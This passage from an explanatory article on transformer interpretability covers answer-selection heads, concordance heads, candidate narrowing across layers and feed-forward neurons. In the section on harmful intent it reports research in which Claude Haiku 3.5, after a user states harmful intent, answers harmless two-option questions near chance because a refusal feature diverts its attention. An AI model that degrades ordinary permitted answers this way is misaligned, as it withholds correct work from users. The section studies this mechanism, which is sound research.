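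The order matters when the model can't answer as easily. According to the post, putting the options first generally lowers accuracy only slightly, but Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 91.6 to 55.2 percent on one type of question. In some of the other results, putting the options first raised accuracy.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) reports a related effect in 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The question always came before the options, and the passage needed to answer it came either first or last. Average accuracy was 69.3 percent with the passage first and 54.5 percent with it last, which was hardly better than leaving the passage out. The models could still repeat the options accurately, so poor recall of the options does not explain the lower accuracy.

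Ok and Lee then changed what the options could draw on:

| Order of the prompt | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | none | 69.3% |
| Passage, question, options | options can't attend to the passage | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | none | 54.5% |
| Question, options, passage | option vectors patched in from the other order | 60.5% |
| Question, options, passage | options repeated at the end | 62.8% |

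These results suggest that models of this size rely heavily on evaluating each option as they process it. However, the patched vectors restored only 6 of the 14.7 points, and they contain much more than information about whether an option is correct.

The options-first tests therefore show that a model can choose an answer without the mark, at least on easy questions. They are weaker evidence that it ignores the mark when one is available. Moving the mark in Claude Haiku 3.5 changed its answer, and results from Wong and colleagues and from Sun and colleagues suggest the same is true of open models, including two from the Llama 3 family.

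### One head, many kinds of relevant content

Finding the same heads in both orders would be less surprising if they did something broader than answer multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues took one of the heads that Kamath and colleagues had studied in Claude Haiku 3.5, called the answer selection head, and looked at what it does across ordinary text. None of the examples in which it was most active was a multiple-choice question.

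The examples included a function for classifying sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. In each, the key contained features that marked some content as relevant, and the query contained features indicating that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The OV circuit then copied the information stored at the marked position. "Correct answer" is one such mark. The head seems to help the model repeat earlier content by finding what the model is about to mention.

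The features differed between kinds of text. For example, the multiple-choice feature in the query was never active together with the sentiment feature in the key. So the head could be doing one general job or several separate ones.

Luger and colleagues passed the correct-answer feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other settings. They were almost unrelated to the correct-answer feature in the residual stream, and the key matrix brought them together. By contrast, for the head that links the two parts of a year, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

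Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer selection head has a single general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is too vague for anyone to tell in advance which new examples would count against their guess.

### Is a banana yellow?

The World War II graph did not show how a model recognises that an option is correct. Kamath and colleagues found part of an answer in prompts with only two candidates, such as yes-or-no questions. Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red.

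One might expect the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the prompt. The researchers found no clear evidence that it does. Instead, two sets of heads check whether the two words fit together, and both can attend from the colour back to "banana":

- Concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits. They turn features from "banana" into a feature for a plausible property, which activates correct-answer features and leads to "Yes".
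- Discordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour does not fit. They write a feature for a discordant statement, which activates features for false statements and leads to "No".

The check takes place in the QK circuit. A yellow feature in the query and a banana feature in the key raise the concordance heads' attention score and lower the discordance heads' score. Replacing yellow with red reverses both effects. "No" therefore receives active support, rather than winning merely because "Yes" lacks it.

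To test this, the researchers kept the word "yellow" in the prompt but weakened a yellow feature and added a red one in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one of these heads could change the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect.

Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product.

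The same heads also help check sums. In "18+5=23", a feature at "23" represents numbers that are 5 apart. This matches the "5", so the concordance heads attend to that token. If the prompt has a 6 instead, the discordance heads attend more. Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first calculates the sum and then compares it with the number given. They describe these conclusions as preliminary and don't yet know how many kinds of property the heads can check. They also didn't test whether the same heads produce the correct-answer mark in the World War II prompt.

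### Wrong answers after a statement of harmful intent

The answer selection heads can also fail to attend to an option that the model has marked as correct. In a study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two options. When a statement that the user intended to do harm came before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. This is close to chance, so the model wasn't reliably choosing the wrong answer either.

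In 93 percent of cases, the correct-answer feature was weaker than before but still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, so the model still had information about which option was right. The answer selection heads themselves often attended more to the wrong option, so the error did not come from a late layer reversing a correct choice.

A competing pair of features caused this. The query now contained a feature that is usually active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature lowered the attention score when the key contained features for harmful content. For a typical answer selection head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the correct-answer feature.

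In the earlier toy example, a harmful-content term of −3 on the correct option would cancel its correct-answer mark. The head would then attend to the options equally, even though the mark was still there.

Weakening the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent. Weakening it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that the feature acts by changing where those heads attend.

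The tests on the key side gave less consistent results. Making the wrong option look more harmful raised accuracy to 81 percent, as the explanation predicts, because the wrong option then also received less attention. But weakening the harmful-content feature on the right option did not consistently restore the right answer. Anthropic's researchers suggest that several features may represent harm, so weakening one leaves the others in place. They also found interactions with parts of the vectors that their features don't capture.

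The base model, before the further training that turns it into an assistant, still answered all 129 questions correctly after the harmful statements. The researchers don't know whether the later training created this mechanism or extended an existing one. They compare the whole study to preliminary results at a lab meeting.

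## In what order do candidates fall away across the layers?

Wong and colleagues could read the chosen option's position in the list from the middle layers, but could read its letter only in layers close to the output. Similarly, in ordinary text, the kind of token seems to become clear before the particular token. The details are harder to establish because most of the evidence comes from lenses, and different lenses can give different results for the same layer.

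### Common words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked the top-ranked token across the layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and used the tuned lens to read the top-ranked token at every layer. They then sorted these tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia as a whole. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text, and those outside the thousand most common make up 35 to 40 percent.

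At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first more than 75 percent of the time, but these tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80 percent of the common early guesses. When a token from outside the thousand most common ranked first at the first layer, it almost never remained first at the last.

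Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". At the first layer, attention has brought little of the context to the last position, so the best guess is a common word. As more information arrives, words that fit the text replace common ones.

However, the tuned lens could produce the same pattern even if the model made no early prediction. If an early state contains little information about the next token, the lens can do no better than give average probabilities, which favour common tokens. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that the lens's constant vector can produce these probabilities by itself.

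Common tokens don't seem to lead in the early layers merely because they dominate the lens's training. When Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens on Pythia-6.9B with the influence of the token "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most frequent top-ranked token in those layers. The test is weaker evidence that the model itself favours "the" at that depth, since the retrained lens still had a constant vector.

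The logit lens gives the opposite result. In the early layers, most of its top-ranked tokens are outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens misreading early states. That is plausible, because a nearly random reading would usually rank one of the tens of thousands of rarer tokens first.

The early states contain some information about the next token. About 20 percent of the common first-layer guesses in Pythia-6.9B matched the final prediction. A lens that always returned the same token would probably do much worse, since "the" makes up only 4 to 5 percent of the text. The state at the last position contains at least the current token, which is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack".

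### Four letters, then one

Multiple-choice questions make the order easier to see. Gupta and colleagues gave each model four solved examples and then a new question. Some of the questions were exam questions with options A to D, and others asked whether a text was positive or negative. They used the tuned lens to track the average rank of each option.

In Pythia-6.9B, tokens outside the valid options fell behind first, and the wrong options later. The valid options rose to the top ranks within the first half of the layers, then competed with each other in the second half. On the exam questions, the leading option kept changing, with some preference for "A" in the middle layers. On the sentiment questions, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

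A patching experiment supports this account without using a lens. Researchers took the state at the last position from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an exam question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Past a certain depth, it answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative".

In three of the models, this switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B, the lens showed the transition too late. The word "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top tokens on sentiment questions, and on exam questions a lowercase letter sometimes took the place of a valid option.

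The patching result is good evidence that, by some middle layer, the state determines what kind of answer the model will give. It is weaker evidence that the model chooses between the options only after that. A patched state might already favour "positive" over "negative", and the experiment counted both words alike. Measuring how often the patched model gave the sentiment question's own answer, and how that changed with depth, would help test this.

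### "New", then "York City"

Some tokens reach the top much earlier than others. Gupta and colleagues sorted the models' predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 passages per category for each model, and recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked the predicted token first. Determiners such as "the" reached first place around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Prepositions and punctuation were also early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20.

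Part of this difference comes from the early preference for common tokens. If a lens ranked "the" first at layer 1 for every text, it would be right at layer 1 whenever the model went on to predict "the", even though nothing in the state indicated that token. The researchers found a similar pattern when they recorded the last time a token reached first place instead of the first time, but a lens that ranked "the" first at layer 1 and kept it there would also score well on that measure.

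Evidence from the logit lens, which does not favour common tokens in early layers in this way, makes the difference more convincing. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer's whole distribution was from the final one. In an answer by gpt-oss-120B to a science question, words such as "and" and "is" often came close to their final distribution in fairly early layers. The tokens after "+" and "=", and answers such as "13" and "(D)", did so only in deep layers. Once "13" had appeared in the answer, it surfaced in earlier layers when the model produced it again. This would fit attention heads copying it, though the researchers did not test for that.

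Chen and colleagues also found that answers with a larger share of late-settling tokens tended to be more accurate. The correlation averaged 0.69 across eight model settings and four sets of hard questions, but each correlation was based on only five groups of answers, and the values ranged from −0.66 to 0.98.

The layer at which the correct token becomes the top candidate also varies within a single answer. Gupta and colleagues asked for facts such as the location of the Statue of Liberty, where the answer "New York City" takes three tokens. For correct three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the top around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. For one-token answers, the token reached the top around layer 15. When the model predicts "New", every other place is a candidate, but once "New" is part of the text, there are far fewer alternatives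 to "York".

However, the averages come from partly different questions, which may differ in difficulty. For two-token answers, there were 353 usable Pythia prompts for the first token and 2,085 for the second. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the second token of a two-token answer still emerged in an earlier layer than the first, but the first token of a longer answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer. The researchers suggest that a wrong fact takes less effort to start, but this is a guess.

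### Three phases in eight models

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) looked for stages in the narrowing in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a tuned lens for each model and examined its matrices as well as its predictions. Each matrix corrects some directions of the residual stream more strongly than others, and they compared the most strongly corrected directions between neighbouring layers. The similarity rose at first, stayed high for a long stretch and then fell. They placed one stage boundary at the end of the rise and another at the start of the fall.

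They used two measures to follow the candidates. Hit@1 is the share of positions where a lens ranks the token the model finally predicts first, and Hit@5 is the share where it ranks that token in the top five. If Hit@1 is 30 percent and Hit@5 is 60 percent, the token ranks second to fifth at 30 percent of positions. That share shrinks as the two measures get closer.

They also measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a set of vectors varies. If a thousand states each consisted of 5,000 numbers but differed almost entirely along three directions, their effective rank would be close to 3.

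| Phase | Share of depth | Hit@1, tuned lens | Hit@1, logit lens | Change in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding | 19.8% | rises to about 35% | about 1% | states spread over more directions |
| Middle | 59.0% | rises to about 56% | 3–10% | spread stays about the same |
| Final | 21.2% | rises further | 30–50% | large updates along few directions |

The paper gives the tuned lens's Hit@1 at the first layer as about 20 percent in some passages and 28 to 33 percent in another. By either figure, the token that the model finally ranks first already ranks first at a substantial minority of positions. Hit@5 is about twice Hit@1 at the first layer, but only 1.2 to 1.5 times Hit@1 in the final phase.

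In Lombardo and colleagues' interpretation, early layers place several candidates in the residual stream in overlapping directions. The long middle phase then raises one candidate above the others, but in a form that the unembedding can't yet decode. In the final phase, the layers write that candidate in the direction that the unembedding uses for its token, which they think is why the logit lens suddenly improves.

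In deeper models, most of the extra layers belong to the middle phase. For every ten layers added in the Qwen2.5 family, the middle phase grew by about nine, the first by about one and the last not at all. In OLMo2, the corresponding numbers were about six, three and one. The researchers propose that setting up the candidates and writing out the winner each need a fairly fixed number of layers, so a deeper model can use the rest to tell the candidates apart.

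This evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge. They did not remove or patch anything to test whether a phase does what its name suggests. Their effective rank also describes states from many positions together, so it can rise because the states for different texts become less alike, even if no single state contains more candidates.

The boundaries may also be less sharp than the names suggest. The method always places one boundary in each half of the network, so it would divide even a completely gradual process into three parts. The similarity curves do have the expected shape, and the boundaries moved little when the researchers varied how many directions they compared. But Hit@1 rises smoothly through all three phases.

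### When the top token stops changing

In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) asked at which layer the logit lens's top token becomes final. Suppose the top tokens at layers 1 to 8 are "a", "the", "Mary", "the", "Mary", "Mary", "Mary" and "Mary". "Mary" first leads at layer 3 but becomes final only at layer 5, because "the" leads again at layer 4.

Hu tested six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters on nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films. In five of the six, more than half of the generated tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. gpt-oss-20B had the highest share, at 85 percent, and half of its tokens settled more than 87 percent of the way through the layers.

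The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, at 33 percent. It was the only base model in the set, and it tended to repeat itself under greedy decoding. One run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 distinct tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the low figure may reflect this repetition more than how the model handles new text.

Before the top token settled, the uncertainty had already fallen. The entropy of the lens's distribution first rose with depth and then dropped around the middle of the network. Entropy can drop without a winner, because two strong rivals are enough to keep the result open. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If two of them then have 48 percent each and the others 2 percent each, it is 1.24 bits, but either of the two leaders can still win. This is the same order as in the multiple-choice experiment, found with a different lens on ordinary generated text.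 (The tokens below first place settle later still, according to Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*.)

The names circuit also fits with late settling. GPT-2 small's three name movers are in the tenth and eleventh of its 12 layers, so "Mary" gets much of its direct support in the last quarter of the network.

But the logit lens may show tokens settling later than they actually do. In the middle phase described by Lombardo and colleagues, the tuned lens ranked the final token first in up to about 56 percent of positions, while the logit lens did so in at most 10 percent. Some of the tokens that Hu counts as settling late may therefore have already ranked first for many layers, unless the tuned lens was predicting final tokens that the model had not yet computed.

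Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested whether a model could stop at a middle layer and use its prediction from that layer. They let each model stop when its logits were similar enough to the final ones, which they had computed in advance. With a loss of up to 5 points of accuracy allowed, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7 percent of its layers on exam questions, while Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B could skip less than 0.2 percent. The newer models came to resemble their final output later, except for gpt-oss-20B, which could skip 7.3 percent.

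Hu found the latest settling in the same model, but the two studies measure different things. Wei and colleagues compared the logits of all 201,088 tokens at once, and most of those tokens have no real chance of coming next. The overall pattern of logits was close to its final form early on, but the list of the ten highest kept changing. When the top logits are close together, small differences can change which token ranks first while hardly affecting the overall similarity.

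### Shrinking or replacement

The three main studies broadly agree about the order, although they use different models and measures:

| | Gupta and colleagues | Lombardo and colleagues | Hu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | tuned | tuned, compared with logit | logit |
| Models | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Early layers | common tokens lead | final token leads in 20–35% of positions | entropy rises |
| Middle layers | valid options gather, then compete | one candidate gains | entropy falls |
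| Late layers | one option wins | winner becomes readable | most top tokens settle |
| Causal test of the order | patching, for fixed options | none | none |

Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Lens*, counted the candidates at each layer, defining them as the smallest set of tokens that together had 60 percent of the logit lens's probability. The set grew in some layers and shrank in others, so the model does not start with a full list and just cross tokens off. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, rose and stayed high for many layers, and fell only near the end.

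Neighbouring layers shared many of their candidates, but small changes can add up over many layers. If each layer kept a random 80 percent of the previous layer's candidates, only about 11 percent of the original set would be left after ten layers. Gradual change is therefore compatible with the finding that most of the candidates leading at the first layer are eventually overtaken.

The layers that add candidates also seem to matter for the answer. Ali and colleagues skipped either the layers where entropy rose most or those where it fell most while models answered exam questions. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping the layers where entropy rose was also more harmful in three of the four Gemma models, but in the fourth, Gemma2-2B-it, skipping the layers where it fell was more harmful. This is causal evidence that the layers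 that add candidates are important, but it doesn't show that they are important because they add candidates, since a layer does many other things that later layers may depend on.

A token can also lead, fall behind and lead again. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, gave GPT-2 questions together with several documents, one of which contained the answer. In logit lens readings, the correct token typically first took the lead in the middle or later layers. The gap between that layer and the layer where the prediction settled was widest, on average, when the document with the answer was in the middle of the text.

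The tokens that the logit lens ranks highest sometimes change language between layers. In *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), Llama3-8B read the German numbers from one to seven. The lens showed mostly English tokens in the middle layers and German ones later. If the English "four" appears before the German "vier", "vier" may have overtaken "four" as a candidate. Or the middle layers may represent the number itself, which the lens can display only as a word, and the later layers put it into German. In that case, "four" was not a rejected candidate, just as "consciousness" was not one when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five.

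Candidates are mostly replaced by others in the early layers, while in the later layers the set of candidates mostly shrinks. The evidence for the shrinking is stronger, because both lenses show it and both come closer to the model's real output in the later layers. The results for the early layers depend heavily on the lens. With the tuned lens, the first candidates are common words that soon drop out, whereas with the logit lens they are mostly rare words, and it is doubtful whether these were ever candidates.

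The pace of the change also depends on the model. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) used the logit lens to follow words that people had suggested as continuations of a sentence. The words with the highest final probabilities typically already ranked highest at the first layer. In Pythia, their probabilities then grew gradually across the layers, but in GPT-2 they changed sharply between the last two layers.

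## How much of the narrowing happens outside attention?

A lens reads the residual stream after a whole layer, so it can't show whether attention or the feed-forward layer moved a candidate up. The 26 components of the circuit for names are all attention heads, but the task also depends on feed-forward layers. Researchers left those layers running when they tested the circuit, and GPT-2 small fails the task without the feed-forward layers after the first.

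This test is crude because it removes 11 of the model's 12 feed-forward layers at once, so the later heads receive inputs unlike any in normal use. The failure shows that the model needs these layers for the task, but they might only prepare information for the heads without helping to choose between "Mary" and "John". A closer look requires knowing what individual neurons write.

### What one neuron adds

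Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has two learned vectors. The input vector $k_i$ determines how active the neuron is, and the output vector $w_i$ determines what it writes. The layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, w_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector at the current position and $f$ is the non-linear function. Apart from the final normalisation, neuron $i$ directly adds $m_i\,(u_v \cdot w_i)$ to the logit of token $v$. Since $u_v \cdot w_i$ is the same in every text, each neuron has a fixed list of tokens whose logits it raises or lowers, and only the strength of the effect, $m_i$, changes. An attention head's list, by contrast, depends on the content at the positions it attends to.

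*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) examines these lists. It builds on 2021 work describing the layer as a memory, in which $k_i$ detects a pattern and $w_i$ is the stored response. One neuron in GPT-2 small most strongly raises "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Graduate students looked for common themes in the 30 highest tokens of each of 120 neurons, and could assign about 37 percent of the tokens to a theme, compared with 16 percent for random vectors.

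The lists also predict the effect of switching neurons on. Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons that raise the scores of words such as "safe" and "thank" and held them at a high activation while GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, although the model's predictions of ordinary text got slightly worse. Banning a list of words reduced the share only to 46.9 percent.

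To find out whether feed-forward layers mostly promote or eliminate tokens, they looked at layers where the leading token changed. They took the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each of these layers of a 24-layer GPT-2 and calculated what each one added to the token's logit:

| Leading token | Highest addition | Average | Lowest addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the lead and keeps it | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
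| Loses the lead | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

On average, these neurons barely changed the logits of the tokens that lost the top rank. Geva and colleagues conclude that such tokens lose it because the logits of other tokens rise above theirs. The result depends on the baseline, however. If the same neurons raise a typical rival's logit by 1, a token whose logit rises by only 0.1 has dropped by 0.9 relative to that rival. The table also leaves out more than 4,000 other neurons in each layer.

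### Suppression near the output

In the last two layers of that model, some neurons did push the leading token down strongly. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that this is part of a wider pattern. They compared five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting points, and described three kinds of neuron:

- Prediction neurons raise a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leave most others about where they were.
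- Suppression neurons lower such a set, for example all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two. One of them raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, then the balance shifts suddenly towards suppression neurons at the very end. The pattern was nearly identical in all five copies and largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues therefore amend the earlier conclusion to say that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress tokens.

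Neurons that suppress years are active far more often when the next token is a year than when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. If several prediction neurons together add 6 to the logits of years and suppression neurons subtract 2, the logits still rise, but by 4 instead of 6. This resembles the hedging explanation for copy suppression.

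In some newer models, the same neuron can promote a token on one prompt and suppress it on another. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found a neuron in CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing programs, whose activation averaged −1.04 on some prompts and 1.29 on others. A negative activation reverses the neuron's effect, so the tokens it would otherwise promote are suppressed, and vice versa. GPT-2's activation function hardly goes below zero, so each neuron pushes a given token mainly in one direction. In models such as CodeLlama, the output vector alone does not show whether a neuron promotes or suppresses a token.

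Feed-forward neurons can also change the candidates by making attention heads attend to the start of the text, which switches the heads off. In GPT-2 medium, the vector a typical head copies from there is about one-nineteenth as long as those it copies from other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that makes a head in layer 5 attend to the start. When they removed the neuron's contribution from the head's input, the head attended less to the start and wrote a longer vector into the residual stream.

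### Less confidence, same order

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium puzzled Gurnee and colleagues. Its weights were among the largest in the model. Because training penalises large weights, the neuron was probably doing something useful. Yet its output raised or lowered all logits by almost the same amount, which barely changes the probabilities.

The neuron works through the final normalisation. It writes a long vector in a direction that the unembedding almost ignores. The normalisation then divides the whole residual stream by a larger number, which brings all the logits closer together. Doubling the divisor has the same effect as a temperature of 2, so the leading token becomes less probable but the order stays the same. (In GPT-2, the normalisation also adds an offset that does not shrink, so two nearly tied tokens can still change places.)

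Such neurons are called entropy neurons. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on six of them in GPT-2 small. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale removed a large part of the effect for the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. About a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream have almost no effect on the logits, and the six neurons write almost exclusively along these. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

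Attention can set off this loss of confidence. When GPT-2 small processes 100 tokens of random text twice in a row, its induction heads make the second copy easy to predict, and one entropy neuron becomes much more active. Holding that neuron at its average activation from the first copy lowered the output's entropy by up to 70 percent. When Stolfo and colleagues instead made three induction heads attend only to the start of the text, the neuron's activation fell nearly to its level in the first copy. The heads narrow the prediction to the token that followed in the first copy, and the neuron keeps the model from becoming overconfident in it.

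Stolfo and colleagues also described token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is. One in Pythia 410M makes the model less confident by lowering the scores of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. It does this rather than fall back on common words because the model already tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur. Unlike entropy neurons, token frequency neurons directly change the gaps between scores, so they can also change how the tokens rank.

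A later experiment supports the explanation of entropy neurons. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation from GPT-2 models by replacing its varying divisor with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and training the models briefly to adjust. The models' predictions got only slightly worse. Replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with averages raised the loss in the original GPT-2 medium, but the same replacement had no effect in the version without normalisation.

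That version was also overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of three neurons is not the only cause. The extra training also contributed to the neurons' decline, since their effect shrank considerably in a comparison model that received the same training but kept its normalisation.

The same experiment shows that direct logit attribution, which treats the normalisation's divisor as constant, can be inaccurate. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, its estimates were off by an average of 49 percent of the actual direct effect on the correct token's logit. Without normalisation, the error was zero. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, so the error may differ when comparing the logits of two names.

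### "Beats Music is owned by"

Recalling a fact requires both kinds of layer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 prompts in each of two models, the largest GPT-2 and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They describe the process roughly like this:

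1. At the last token of the subject, here "Music", early feed-forward layers add information related to Beats Music.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position.
3. In higher layers, heads attend from the last position to the subject and extract the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple".

The researchers observed the first step by applying the unembedding to the vector at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "suit" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that came from a list of words in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose to nearly half in the higher layers, compared with only about 4 percent for the average of the subject's token embeddings. They also zeroed the outputs of either attention or the feed-forward layers, ten layers at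 a time, and found that the early feed-forward layers were the main source of the related words.

At this position, the feed-forward layers do the opposite of narrowing. They make many attributes available before the model has used the relation to pick one. (These attributes are not candidates for the token after "Iron Man". They become useful only if a later position asks for them.)

For the other steps, the researchers blocked attention from the last position to particular parts of the prompt, over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking access to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and the critical layers were earlier. This order is good evidence that the relation reaches the last position before the attribute does.

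The heads extracted the attribute in about 70 percent of the predictions. Their weights often contain the link between subject and attribute, so a head may turn information about Beats Music into "Apple" as it copies that information. Attention heads therefore seem to store some facts themselves, as well as moving facts stored in feed-forward layers.

The answer usually does not depend on a single head either. In the Colosseum example from Chughtai and colleagues, some heads raised the logits of words connected with the Colosseum, and others raised those of countries in general. Suppose the first group adds 2 to both "Italy" and "Rome", and the second adds 2 to both "Italy" and "France". Either group alone would leave "Italy" tied with another token. Together they add 4 to "Italy" and 2 to each of the others. If the three logits started equal, "Italy" ends up with 79 percent of the probability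 among them.

### A large update can leave the choice alone

Attention and feed-forward layers can also be compared by the length of the vectors they write. Lombardo and colleagues measured the ratio of the two lengths in each of their three phases. In the first phase, feed-forward updates were 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as attention updates in the Qwen2.5 models, while the two were closer in length in OLMo2. The lengths were more balanced in the middle phase, and feed-forward updates were longer in both families in the final phase. Updates as a whole also grew by up to ten times in the final phase.

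It would be easy to conclude that feed-forward layers make the final choice. But an update's length says little about its effect on the candidates. If an update adds the vector $\Delta h$ to the final residual stream, then before normalisation it changes the gap between the two names by

$$\Delta(z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}) = (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot \Delta h$$

Suppose $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ has length 2. An update of length 1 in that direction raises the logit difference by 2. An update of length 10 at right angles to it leaves the difference unchanged, or shrinks it once the normalisation has divided by the larger total. Entropy neurons produce this kind of long update.

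A long update can also raise the scores of several candidates equally, as the later feed-forward layers of Olmo 7B Instruct did with the answer letters. If an update changes where a later head attends, it can have a large effect even when it is short.

At many positions, the tuned lens ranked the model's eventual top token first before the final phase began, so the large feed-forward updates in that phase may mostly make an existing choice readable. Without interventions, the ratios can't show how much either kind of layer contributes to the choice.

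### Four closing parentheses

Rai and colleagues compared heads and neurons on a task where the candidates are easy to list. A line of code such as `print(str(str(str(123` needs four closing parentheses. All seven models they tested have a single token for each of one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so there are four candidates for the next token. Every model was always right when the answer was one or two, but all the GPT-2 models failed every time when it was four.

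The researchers applied the unembedding to each head's and each neuron's output and checked whether it favoured the correct token over the other three. They counted a component as accurate on a version of the task if it did so at least 70 percent of the time. For CodeLlama-7b, the results were as follows:

| | Total | Accurate on one version | On two | On all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 1 |
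| Feed-forward neurons | 131,072 | 852 | 6 | 0 |

The head that was accurate on all four versions was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96 percent. It attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. Most other components raise the right token along with wrong ones, or raise the same token whatever the prompt requires. The neuron with the reversible list, for example, raises both three and four parentheses when its activation is positive, so it can't distinguish between them.

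All these contributions are added to the same logits, and Rai and colleagues argue that errors occur when the faulty contributions outweigh the sound ones. Suppose the sound components add 4 to the right token's lead over its closest rival, and the faulty ones subtract 5. The right token ends up 1 behind, even though part of the model computes the right answer. Multiplying the sound contributions by 1.5 puts it 1 ahead.

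They tested this by ranking the components on training examples and multiplying the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, boosting ten heads raised accuracy on four parentheses from 0 to about 100 percent. Boosting up to 60 heads worked for every model except GPT-2 small, and they could not explain why it failed there. This is strong evidence that most of the models already contained components that favoured the right answer. However, the prompts followed a fixed template, so the gains may be smaller on ordinary code. On a general programming test, boosting 20 heads left the scores of two of three models about the same and raised Llama2-7b's from 11.6 to 17.1 percent.

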